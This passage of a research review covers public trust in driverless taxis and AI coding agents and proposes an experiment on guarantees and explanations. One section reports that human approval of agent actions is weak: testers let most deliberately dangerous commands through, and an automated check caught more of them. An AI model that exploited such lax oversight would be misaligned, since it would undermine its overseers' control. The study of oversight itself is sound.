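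Ridership and public opinion can change in different ways because few people ride and because the number of rides depends on how many taxis are available. Much of Waymo's growth came from opening in new cities. A commuter in Austin who was willing to ride in 2023 had to wait for the service to open there, so her first ride doesn't mean her trust has increased.

Riders do feel more comfortable than other people. For Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), researchers surveyed 5,119 adults in February. Of those who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. The gap of 35 percentage points has two parts:

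gap = effect of riding on the riders + difference that existed before they rode.

The survey can't show how much of the difference comes from riding itself and how much from comfortable people being more likely to ride. Riders who feel comfortable make up about 2% of adults (40% of the 5% who have ridden), and comfortable non-riders make up nearly 5%. So about 30% of comfortable people have ridden, compared with 3% of everyone else. If riding changed nobody's mind, comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely as others to try it. That is possible, since nervous people can avoid the service, but the Guangzhou result suggests that riding has some effect too.

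Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% of riders in a survey by the company Cox Automotive said their view of autonomous vehicles had improved. Those riders had chosen to ride and had to remember what they thought beforehand, so their answers don't establish that riding changed their views.

The Cox sample may also be unusual. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Scripps News) reports that 18% of respondents had used a robotaxi, more than three times Pew's figure. That share of American adults would be nearly 50 million people, but Waymo had probably given only about 40 million rides in total by October, many of them to regular customers.

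People may also choose a driverless taxi for reasons other than how well it drives. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County. Among women, 21% considered driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with a driver, such as Uber. But only 9% of all residents considered driverless taxis safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. A woman may therefore choose a driverless taxi because she prefers to be alone in the car, even if she trusts its driving no more than an Uber driver's.

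### After crashes, recalls and safety reports

Attitudes have worsened after serious crashes. In a 2018 AAA poll, 73% of American drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63% in late 2017. Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, connects the rise with several widely reported crashes, two of them fatal. This is plausible, but the polls were months apart, so other news could have contributed. AAA also found that fear rose from 55% to 68% between 2022 and 2023 (Automotive Fleet, 2023), so these answers can change a lot in a year.

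It is harder to tell whether such events change what riders do. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three of the company's cars drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. Within days, Waymo also filed recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, and storms interrupted its service in the San Francisco Bay Area.

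If ridership falls that month, the closures could be the cause rather than a loss of trust in Waymo. Requests for short city trips that never used a freeway would be better evidence of trust than completed rides. Waymo has that information but does not seem to have published it.

No published study seems to have measured how Waymo's safety reports affect trust or use, either. The latest report covers 271.3 million miles and puts injury crashes 82% below the human rate and serious ones 95% below it. In the Cox survey, 64% of people who had never ridden in an autonomous vehicle said they would want one to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Waymo's taxis already are, by the company's figures, but these people may not have seen the figures or may not have believed a company's account of its own product. It may also be that more safety would not persuade them.

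An accurate average can leave out what a passenger needs to know. Taxis with a very good overall record were repeatedly entering construction zones, and a commuter who passed one every day would not have learned this from the 82% figure.

In a September 2026 post, Waymo states beside the safety figures that its driving system "undergoes a formal safety review before deployment". This is the nearest thing to a guarantee in Waymo's publicity, but "formal" here describes a review against acceptance criteria, not a mathematical proof. Because Waymo makes the same statement to everyone, nobody can compare riders who received it with riders who didn't.

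### How programmers supervise AI agents

AI coding agents write software and take actions such as running commands, deleting files and installing programs. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Companies can record how users respond to these requests, so there is much more evidence of how people behave with agents than with driverless taxis.

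Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that newer users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (continuous stretches of work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this pattern to people no longer checking every step and instead stepping in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, which fits this explanation.

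The figures don't prove that individual users became more trusting, because less trusting users may have quit. If 20 of 100 new users always let the agent run freely and the other 80 never do, the share who let it run freely is 20%. If 50 of those 80 then stop using the agent, the share rises to 40%, even though no one has become more trusting. The users with 750 sessions were also unusually active. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up in the previous five months, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day.

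Users who do receive permission requests approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate could be sensible. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time.

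In signal detection terms, F was therefore 0.864. If the testers approved harmless requests as often as real users approve requests in general, H was about 0.97, which gives a d′ of 0.78 and a c of −1.49. They would then have had some ability to recognise danger but an extreme bias towards approval. They also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

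The testers were not working on their own projects, so people with valuable files might be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing permission requests with an automated check, which it said had blocked 89% of the same commands. But in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 33.6% of 107 software practitioners also said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, not trust.

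### Riskier actions

Most programmers say they are more cautious when an agent's action could do more damage. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete files or to gain extra permissions on the computer, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent full administrator access.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a weaker pattern when they asked 203 developers about their habits. 21% said they often approved requests to read passwords and other sensitive files without reviewing the requests closely, compared with 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools. Developers made some distinction between actions, but 64% said they often approved at least one of the seven kinds of action without close review.

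Sixty-five of the developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Most worryingly, they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, people who had received a full diagnosis checked it more when they faced a higher fall. One difference is that a programmer may see hundreds of requests in a day, and the danger is much less vivid than a 70-metre drop. Some actions on a critical system are also harmless, such as changing a comment in medical software.

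Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may hear about more problems, but the association remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether developers heard of the problems before or after they began approving actions this way.

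Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for only 2.1%. A task's criticality could still matter more than the second figure suggests, because each activity includes both trivial and dangerous tasks. The large differences between developers suggest that an experiment comparing different people needs large groups, or those differences could hide the effect of a guarantee.

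### Limits, plans and reasons

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% being able to see what the agent does and why, 34% limits on what it can do, and 19% being able to undo its mistakes. Hancock and colleagues similarly found that performance matters most for trust in robots.

Limits on what an agent can do are the closest thing to a guarantee that programmers commonly use. A sandbox confines an agent to one part of a computer. If the sandbox has no faults, the agent can't touch files elsewhere, whatever it decides. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Like compensation, a sandbox works by reducing what people could lose, whereas a proof that the agent makes good decisions would have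 to change their opinion of the agent.

People also use explanations, but they often ignore them. Two-thirds of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they checked an agent's displayed reasoning or its record of actions, yet 42.1% sometimes skipped the reasoning because they were short of time, tired or given too much information. People seem to engage more with a plan that the agent presents before starting work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual requests. A plan may be easier to judge than a technical command, but it also gives people more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that plans help them catch mistakes.

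One programmer told Salerno and colleagues, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to," and kept using it anyway. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. In these cases, people may rely on the agent more because of deadlines than because of what they believe about it.

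A company's default settings can also change behaviour. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, so many users no longer had to choose between approving each action and letting the agent run. Later figures will probably show agents doing much more without approval, even if nobody trusts them more. Anthropic published its 89% figure when it announced the change. If it had instead let users choose the setting and shown the figure to a random half of them, it could have measured whether the assurance made people more willing to let the agent work alone.

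## What would an adequate experiment have to include?

Nobody has run the experiment proposed below. It combines what the existing evidence suggests is needed: Winikoff's three factors (guarantees, explanations and criticality), real money, and vehicles that differ in how trustworthy they are.

Participants supervise a simulated delivery vehicle through its front camera as it drives around a town and avoids obstacles such as parked vans and roadworks. Before each manoeuvre, they have a few seconds to press a stop button. If they press it, a remote operator steers the vehicle past the obstacle. Each participant supervises four drives, with 20 obstacles per drive. The experimenter can tell from the button presses which manoeuvres a person doubts, although a taxi passenger has less control than these participants do.

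### Stakes and trustworthiness

Participants earn 10 cents for each correct manoeuvre they allow. A wrong manoeuvre leaves the vehicle stuck and late in two of the drives, costing them 10 cents, and causes a crash in the other two, costing them 90 cents. Pressing the button neither earns nor costs anything. By the threshold L / (L + B), participants gain on average by letting the vehicle go ahead if its chance of being right is above 50% when a mistake would cause a delay, and above 90% when it would cause a crash. The obstacles and the time to respond stay the same, so only the penalty for a mistake changes.

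At each level of stakes, participants supervise one trustworthy vehicle, which gets 19 of its 20 manoeuvres right, and one untrustworthy vehicle, which gets 14 right. Both run the same decision-making program, but the untrustworthy one has worse sensors and misses more obstacles in mist.

| Average result per manoeuvre for someone who never presses the button | Trustworthy vehicle | Untrustworthy vehicle |
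| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay at stake | +9 cents | +4 cents |
| Crash at stake | +5 cents | −20 cents |

Participants who rely completely on the vehicle lose money only when it is untrustworthy and could crash. In that case they lose €4 over a drive, so participants need a starting balance that covers the loss. Even the trustworthy vehicle makes one mistake per drive, because overtrust could not be detected if the vehicle were flawless.

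### Guarantees and explanations

A third of the participants get no guarantee. Another third read that in 300 tests the vehicle never steered towards an obstacle its sensors had detected. The rest read that engineers have proved it never will. Both statements say they do not cover obstacles the sensors miss. Because the property and the limits are the same, a difference in trust between the test group and the proof group would show how a proof affects trust compared with test results.

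An adequate experiment would have to tell participants which specific property the proof guarantees. In the robo-adviser experiment, Tausch and colleagues told people that the proof ensured FinBot "reliably delivers the results it is supposed to deliver", without naming those results. That promise is too vague for anyone to judge whether participants understood its limits correctly.

All participants, including those without a guarantee, read that the sensors work less well in mist. Otherwise a benefit of the warning could look like a benefit of the guarantee. The text for the group without a guarantee doesn't mention that a proof is missing, because mentioning it might make them suspicious.

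Half of the participants in each group also get a contrastive explanation before every manoeuvre, such as "Passing on the left instead of the right because the left is clear and a van blocks the right." Contrastive explanations are a better candidate than full ones because they produced more trust in Winikoff's experiment. The explanation comes before the manoeuvre so that the supervisor can still stop it.

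The program has to build each explanation from what the sensors detected. If the vehicle reports that the left is clear but the camera shows a barrier there, the participant can tell that the sensors missed it. She may be best at spotting such errors when she has both an explanation and a guarantee. She then knows from the guarantee that the vehicle acts safely on what it has detected, and from the explanation what it has detected, so she only has to check whether anything is missing.

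### Why trustworthiness has to vary

Suppose that without a guarantee, 60% of people would rely on the trustworthy vehicle and 50% on the untrustworthy one. Here are two invented results for the group that reads about a proof.

| Share who rely on the vehicle | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guarantee | 60% | 50% |
| The proof persuades | 75% | 65% |
| The proof informs | 75% | 35% |

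An experiment with only the trustworthy vehicle could not distinguish a guarantee that helps people judge trustworthiness from one that makes them rely on any vehicle, because reliance would rise from 60% to 75% in both cases. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate by varying trustworthiness and measuring reliance.

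Both vehicles come with the same guarantee, so people can't use its presence to tell which is better. They could in a market where only safe firms were able to obtain proofs. The experiment deliberately removes that clue to test whether people use the guarantee's content or just respond to having a guarantee.

*Calibrating Trust through Knowledge* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2018) is the closest earlier experiment. It put people in a simulated self-driving car with an emergency stop button. The car could handle either one or four of the five hazards on the route. Everyone in the two main groups drove once without information about the car, then again after a briefing on what it could and couldn't do.

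| | Less capable car (21 people) | More capable car (12 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust before the briefing (0 to 100) | 32.4 | 54.2 |
| Trust after the briefing | 65.4 | 70.5 |
| Average number of crashes before | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average number of crashes after | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Although the briefing was accurate, people trusted the two cars about equally after it. Khastgir and colleagues present the briefing as a way for manufacturers to close a gap in trust, but the result could also mean that it made people worse at telling a poor car from a good one.

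The design can't show which is right. People rated their trust after each drive, and everyone with the less capable car had crashed on the first one. Most avoided a crash on the second, which could have raised their trust by itself. The briefing always came before the second drive, so practice may have helped as well. A crash also ended the drive, leaving less time for mistaken presses of the stop button, which may partly explain why those presses rose from 0.47 to 2.67 per person after the briefing. In the proposed experiment, a crash therefore costs money but doesn't end the drive, and people are randomly assigned what to read.

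### What to measure, and in what order

Participants should first answer questions about the guarantee, including whether it covers an obstacle that the sensors have missed. Half of the participants should answer the obstacle question only at the end, because it might make people think about the guarantee's limits. The experimenter should keep people who get it wrong in the experiment, because their behaviour shows the effect of misunderstanding the guarantee.

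The experiment would also have to measure how likely people think the vehicle is to succeed, for example by asking, "Of the next 100 obstacles, how many will this vehicle pass safely?" A single question is probably enough. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain to judge 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer. Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy had correlations between 0.87 and 0.93, so people barely distinguished them. Ventura and colleagues also paid a bonus for accurate estimates, which gives people a reason to think without rewarding trust or distrust.

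Participants then choose whether this vehicle or the remote operator should make an extra delivery at the end, for the same payments. Their choice doesn't affect the drive they are about to supervise, so the experimenter can observe everyone's interventions, including those of people who would rather not use the vehicle. After the drive, they answer the belief question and make the choice again. The answers from before the drive show the effect of the guarantee alone, and those from after it show whether people have learned to tell the vehicles apart.

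The stop button measures H and F, the shares of right and wrong manoeuvres that people allow during the drive. The trustworthy vehicle makes only one mistake per drive, which is too few to estimate F for each person, so the analysis has to pool data across people. The button also misses doubts too mild to make someone press it. In *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025) let 206 drivers choose from a wider range of responses to imaginary traffic scenes, from checking their phone to watching the road to taking control. Their choices had no consequences, but a simulator could record similar behaviour by letting people switch between the camera and a word game.

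In the last stage, participants see the vehicle fail. For half of them, its sensors miss a barrier in the mist, which the guarantee did not rule out. The others read in an incident report that the sensors detected the barrier and the vehicle steered towards it anyway. This second failure would mean that the guarantee was false, so the experimenters have to explain afterwards that they staged it. People who had no guarantee see the same failures, so that the experimenters can measure how much worse one looks than the other without a guarantee.

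Participants then answer the belief question and choose again, once immediately and once after ten more successful manoeuvres. The second measurement is necessary because trust can recover. In *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019), an experiment on automated driving, malfunctions lowered trust only temporarily, and giving people information beforehand could prevent the drop. The experiment should record choices as well as ratings because, as *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points out, a car that converses well after a driving failure could regain acceptance before its driving has improved.

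### What the results would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Reliance rises equally for both vehicles | The guarantee or explanation persuades people but doesn't help them judge |
| Reliance rises for the trustworthy vehicle and falls for the other | It improves calibration |
| The proof and the tests have the same effect | People respond to reassurance, not to proof |
| Reliance rises even among people who misunderstand the guarantee | The guarantee works as a slogan |
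| People rely less when a crash is at stake, but their beliefs stay the same | They demand more certainty, and their trust has not fallen |
| Beliefs rise but choices do not | Trust has risen without crossing the threshold for relying |
| Both failures reduce trust equally, but only among people with a guarantee | People thought the guarantee covered everything |

An experimenter needs to measure people's beliefs about the vehicle's safety to interpret their choices. If a proof raised the average person's estimate from 75 to 85 safe manoeuvres in 100, she should still rely on the vehicle when a delay is at stake and still refuse when a crash is. An experimenter who recorded only her choices would wrongly conclude that the proof had no effect.

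A finding of no effect could also be useful if the confidence interval is narrow. If the interval excluded a rise in reliance of more than a few percentage points, a taxi firm would know that publishing its proofs won't attract many passengers, though the proofs might still be worth having for safety.

### How many people it would take

Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs

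n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 is the cut-off for significance at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. If d is 0.30, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 174 people in each group and 348 in all. For a choice that about half of people make, 0.30 standard deviations is 15 percentage points.

That would be enough to find out whether a guarantee makes people rely more. Finding out whether it makes them rely when they should takes an interaction, which is a difference between two differences:

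(change in reliance on the trustworthy vehicle) − (change in reliance on the untrustworthy vehicle).

This calculation uses four group averages, each with its own random error, so the number of people needed in each of the four groups is

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

If the interaction is 0.15, each group needs 4 × 7.84 / 0.0225, or about 1,394 people, for a total of 5,576. This is sixteen times as many as before. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). An interaction has twice the standard error of an average effect, so detecting one of the same size requires four times as many people. If the interaction is also half as large, the required number quadruples again.

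An interaction of 0.15 would mean, for example, that a proof raised reliance on the trustworthy vehicle by about 19 percentage points and on the untrustworthy one by 11. An experiment with 348 people would have about a 10% chance of detecting this interaction. Experiments that did detect it would overestimate its size more than threefold on average.

The factor of sixteen depends on assuming that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, as Gelman stresses in a second post (2023). If the proof instead raised reliance on the trustworthy vehicle by 15 points and lowered reliance on the other by 15, the interaction would be 0.60, and 348 people would be enough. A small experiment could therefore detect a guarantee that greatly improves people's judgement, but it couldn't rule out a slight improvement.

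The experiment has to test whether the proof's effect on reliance differs between the trustworthy and untrustworthy vehicles. Researchers sometimes test each vehicle separately instead, and they might conclude that the proof improved calibration if its effect was significant only for the trustworthy one. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls this bad reasoning because two nearly identical effects can fall on either side of the 5% significance threshold.

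The proposed design has three guarantee groups, so comparing any two of them uses only two-thirds of the participants. If each person supervised just one vehicle, the experiment would need 6 × 1,394 = 8,364 people.

### What repeated measures save and cost

Participants in the proposed design supervise both vehicles, so each of them can serve as her own comparison. Someone who is nervous about all machines will rely less on both, and her nervousness disappears when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other. If r is the correlation between a person's scores in two drives, each guarantee group needs

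n = 4 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

Participants in Tausch and colleagues' study rated their trust before and after hearing how their investment had done, and the two ratings correlated at 0.63. With that correlation, each group would need 1,394 × (1 − 0.63), or about 516 people. Three groups would need 1,548 people instead of 8,364. That is enough to test calibration in the crash drives alone, which matter most.

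The correlation might be lower for choices than for ratings, and a pilot could estimate it. If it were 0.30, the experiment would need 2,928 people.

A small pilot is a poor guide to the size of an effect. With two groups of 20, a true difference of 0.30 standard deviations could easily appear as anything from −0.3 to 0.9. Zhang, Yang and Robert (2021) planned to use a pilot to estimate the effect size in *From the Head or the Heart?*, a proposed experiment on when a car should explain its actions. It is better to decide in advance what size of effect would be worth detecting.

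Repeated measures also change what participants experience. A person who has just lost €4 to one vehicle may distrust the next, and a person who meets two vehicles will compare them, which passengers rarely do. The experimenter should therefore randomise the order of the drives and also analyse each participant's first drive separately, although that analysis could reliably detect only an interaction of about 0.35 or larger.

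Each participant should see only one combination of guarantee and explanation, because someone who has read about a proof can't forget it and would notice if the next vehicle lacked one. This leaves only 258 people for each combination, so the experiment could reliably detect that the two work better together only if the extra benefit were at least about 0.30 standard deviations. Detecting a benefit half that size would take four times as many participants.

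### How published designs compare

| | Guarantee | Explanation | Criticality | Trustworthiness | What participants could lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khastgir and colleagues | Briefing on limits only | Same for all | Same for all | Varied | Points |
| Ventura and colleagues | Disclosure of limits only | Same for all | Same for all | Varied | A bonus |
| Tausch and colleagues | Varied | None | Same for all | Same for all | Nothing |
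| Winikoff (2026) | None | Varied | Not varied separately | Same for all | Nothing |
| Wang, Pynadath and Hill | None | Varied | Same for all | Varied | A simulated mission |
| Jin and colleagues | None | Varied | Varied | Same for all | Nothing |

None of these experiments varied more than two of the four factors. Tausch and colleagues planned their sample size more carefully than most, calculating that they needed 489 people to detect a fairly small difference among their four groups. With about 130 people per group, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations between any two groups.

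Ventura and colleagues' experiment shows why the analysis needs care. They varied what people learned about the AI beforehand and, separately, which set of 15 predictions they saw. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's actual performance on the set that person saw. For ratings of trust, the set explained an average of 31% of the variation in this distance, and the information given beforehand added about 3%. They concluded that experience mattered much more than information.

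But the set also determines the AI's actual performance. If everyone rated every AI at 70, they would be close to the truth for an AI that was right 70% of the time and far from it for one that was right 50% of the time. The set would then explain a lot of the variation in how close people were, even though nobody had learned anything from it. For the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the information another 5.4%. H and F avoid this problem because they record what people did with each vehicle instead of how far their ratings were from a performance level that differs between sets.

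### Can simulated participants help?

Researchers increasingly ask language models to answer as if they were people of a certain age, occupation and outlook. This costs little, and the results can look convincing. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites a project in which simulated participants reproduced about 75% of 156 experiments in psychology and management. However, the models' training data may have included some of those experiments, and a new experiment has no published result that could appear there.

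Simulated participants would be poorly suited to the proposed experiment. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), they can recover the direction of some effects, but they reproduce interactions less well and can distort effect sizes. The calibration question is about an interaction, and the sample size needed depends on how large that interaction is.

*Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) made an unusually direct comparison between people and a model that can interpret video. Twenty people crossed a path in front of a real driverless car, which either stopped for them or drove on. The researchers also gave the model 20 personas, each based on one participant's questionnaire answers, and had it decide second by second whether to walk.

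| | People | Simulated participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average crossing time | 5.07 s | 5.25 s |
| Standard deviation of crossing time | 1.67 s | 0.72 s |
| Trust in the car (1 to 5) | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| Confidence in their decision (1 to 5) | 3.50 | 4.53 |

The simulated and human participants had similar average crossing times and trust, but the simulated participants varied much less. The required sample size rises with the square of the standard deviation, so a researcher who used the simulated data to plan an experiment on crossing times would recruit less than a fifth of the people she needed.

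The simulated participants also missed two misunderstandings that came up among the 20 human participants. The car sometimes displayed a pair of eyes that looked at the pedestrian to show that it was safe to cross, but two people thought the eyes showed where the car was about to go. Three were unsure whether a green light on the car was meant for them or for the car. Researchers piloting an experiment on guarantees need to find similar misreadings, such as the belief that a proof covers what the sensors miss.

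Simulations could still reveal faults in the materials before anyone pays a human participant. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants' reasoning to check whether a question means the same thing to different groups, and does not treat their answers as predictions. If a model answering as a retired teacher takes "the next 100 obstacles" to mean only obstacles in mist, some people might too, and the experimenter can reword the question. She should try several models and wordings, because simulated answers also depend on the model, the phrasing and the order of the options, as *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) notes.

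A few dozen real people should then do the whole task and explain the guarantee in their own words. Simulated answers should not count towards the 1,548, because they would make the results look more certain without adding any evidence about people. Gui and colleagues interviewed researchers who warned against mixing real and synthetic data to enlarge a sample.

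## Why has the full experiment not been run?

In 2017, Winikoff wrote in The Conversation that nobody had run these experiments. He was partly wrong, because researchers had already tested explanations. They have since tested guarantees and criticality too, but usually one at a time. No published experiment seems to have varied all three together for an autonomous system.

Two studies of AI that helps with decisions came closest to the full experiment. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) asked people to rate imaginary uses of AI in sentencing criminals and planning meals. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) asked people in Denmark to choose between imaginary medical systems. Both studies varied the explanation and the seriousness of the decision, but they used information about testing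 instead of a guarantee.

| What varied | Tested? | System | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantee | Rarely | Imaginary robo-adviser (Tausch and colleagues) | Trust ratings, imaginary investments |
| Explanation | Often, including before 2017 | Simulated scout robot (Wang, Pynadath and Hill) | Trust ratings, decisions |
| Criticality | A few times | Assistant in virtual reality (the Berlin experiment) | Trust ratings, amount of checking |
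| Guarantee and explanation | Only with a substitute for the guarantee | AI for sentencing and meals (Ashoori and Weisz) | Trust ratings |
| Guarantee and criticality | Only with a certificate | AI for hiring and music (De Almeida and colleagues) | Trust ratings, stated intentions |
| Explanation and criticality | Yes | Videos of simulated cars (Jin and colleagues) | Trust ratings, stated intentions |
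| All three | Only with a substitute for the guarantee | AI for sentencing and meals (Ashoori and Weisz), medical AI (Ploug and colleagues) | Trust ratings, stated choices |

Explanations still get most of the attention. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) reports that about 52% of the articles it covers try to build appropriate trust by making systems more transparent. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), explaining a language model's plans made no significant difference to how much people trusted the model. Winikoff cites an experiment on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not improve understanding but did help people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

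### Two near misses

Ashoori and Weisz varied seven features of each scenario, which gave 128 combinations. Three of the features resemble Winikoff's factors: whether the AI helped to set a prison sentence or a meal plan, whether people could examine the model to see exactly why it had made a decision, and whether information about the model's training, testing and accuracy was available. Each of the 320 participants rated one prison scenario and one meal scenario.

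On a four-point scale, trustworthiness averaged 2.4 for meals and 2.0 for prison sentences. It averaged 2.4 for models that people could examine and 2.1 for those they couldn't. It averaged 2.4 when people had information about training and testing, and 2.0 when they didn't.

However, participants never saw an explanation or a test result. They only read that such information would be available, so they may have been rewarding openness. One participant wrote about the missing information, "It makes me think they are hiding something." A guarantee differs from openness because it states what the system will do, whereas an openly published accuracy figure could be very low.

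Prison sentences also differ from meal plans in more than how much harm a mistake does. Winikoff left sentencing out of his 2018 argument because people may think no machine should decide sentences. Some of Ashoori and Weisz's participants objected that an AI lacks empathy or morality, but nobody raised this about meal plans. That objection may partly explain the lower ratings for prison sentences.

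One participant suggested that explanations matter more when the stakes are high, as with a life sentence rather than a taco. The ratings showed no significant sign of this. But with 640 ratings, the study could reliably detect a difference between high and low stakes only if the value of being able to examine the model changed by about 0.3 points, which is as large as its average effect. Ashoori and Weisz tested for interactions between pairs of features, but not among three.

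In Ploug and colleagues' survey, 1,027 Danes each made 12 choices, picking one of three systems or none each time. The researchers estimated from these choices how much weight people gave to each feature. Whether a doctor was responsible for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the weight, explanation 27.3%, testing for bias 14.8%, performance 6.6% and the severity of the disease only 1.5%.

That last figure shows that people didn't much mind whether hospitals used AI only for less severe diseases or for very severe ones as well. Criticality could still affect how much a patient wants an explanation, but the analysis couldn't detect this because it gave explanation the same weight for mild and severe diseases.

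The weights also depend on the options researchers offer. Performance counted for little partly because even the worst AI was as good as a doctor. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar survey of 3,000 Americans that included worse systems, and in that survey performance mattered most. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that beat specialists than one that was worse than a general practitioner. An experiment can therefore measure only what a particular guarantee adds in a particular situation, not how important guarantees are in general.

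No researcher seems to have explained why the full experiment is missing, so the reasons below are partly inference.

### The shortage of real guarantees

Few autonomous systems on sale come with a proof of anything their users care about, so researchers who want to test people's reactions to a proof usually invent one. Tausch and colleagues made up a robo-adviser called FinBot and attributed its certificate to a real department of TÜV, which they chose because people in Germany know TÜV. That department did not yet certify AI systems. Participants knew the investment was imaginary, so the deception was mild, but some may have left believing that TÜV certifies robo-advisers.

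Deception becomes more serious as an experiment becomes more realistic. If researchers told half the passengers of a real taxi firm about a proof that didn't exist, some might accept a ride they would otherwise have refused, and they could be hurt. Only a firm with a true guarantee could run this experiment ethically, by showing the guarantee to some customers and not to others.

Researchers also need to describe accurately what has been proved. In *The Trust-Safety Divide*, Salehi Fathabadi writes that engineers can now prove that autonomous vehicles "will never violate traffic safety constraints". She cites a 2013 article by Fisher, Dennis and Webster. But that same year, Dennis and Fisher advised proving only that a program never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. An experiment that used Salehi Fathabadi's wording would test how people respond to a promise that no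 manufacturer could honestly make.

A simulation avoids most of this difficulty. Experimenters can write a small decision-making program for a simulated delivery vehicle, prove that it never steers towards an obstacle it has detected, and run the 300 tests. Participants would then read true statements about the vehicle they were supervising, and only the staged failure at the end would involve deception.

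### Danger

Researchers can't expose people to a real risk of being run over, so a safe substitute has to be much milder. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), participants cross in front of a real vehicle that starts 4.3 metres away and moves at no more than 0.2 metres per second, so it would need over 20 seconds to reach them. A safety passenger stops the crossing if there is any risk. The participant then counts as "dead" and fails that crossing, but actually loses only time.

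Other researchers try to change how dangerous a situation seems. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), one group watched videos about the weaknesses of self-driving cars and the accidents they might have, while another watched videos about how such cars prevent accidents. The videos changed more than criticality because they also gave people different reasons to believe that the car would work, and the reassuring video was itself a kind of assurance.

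Recorded drives can show much worse situations. Participants in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) saw one car avoid a vehicle that had run a red light and another avoid an object that fell onto the road at night. But the viewers were in no danger.

A useful experiment is still possible despite this obstacle, though a perfect one isn't. The 70-metre drop in the Berlin experiment changed how carefully some people checked, although nobody could fall. Experimenters can also attach financial penalties to mistakes. But small payments can't reproduce the very high level of certainty that a deadly decision requires. Someone who responds sensibly when a vehicle has to be right 90% of the time may have no idea whether it meets a threshold of 99.9999%.

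### Verification and psychology

The experiment needs people who can prove things about programs and people who can measure trust, and they seldom work together. *Verifiably Safe and Trusted Human-AI Systems* (2023) calls approaches that combine the two fields "less considered". One exception is Tausch and colleagues, whose team combined psychology with formal verification and received seed funding from a research centre in 2023.

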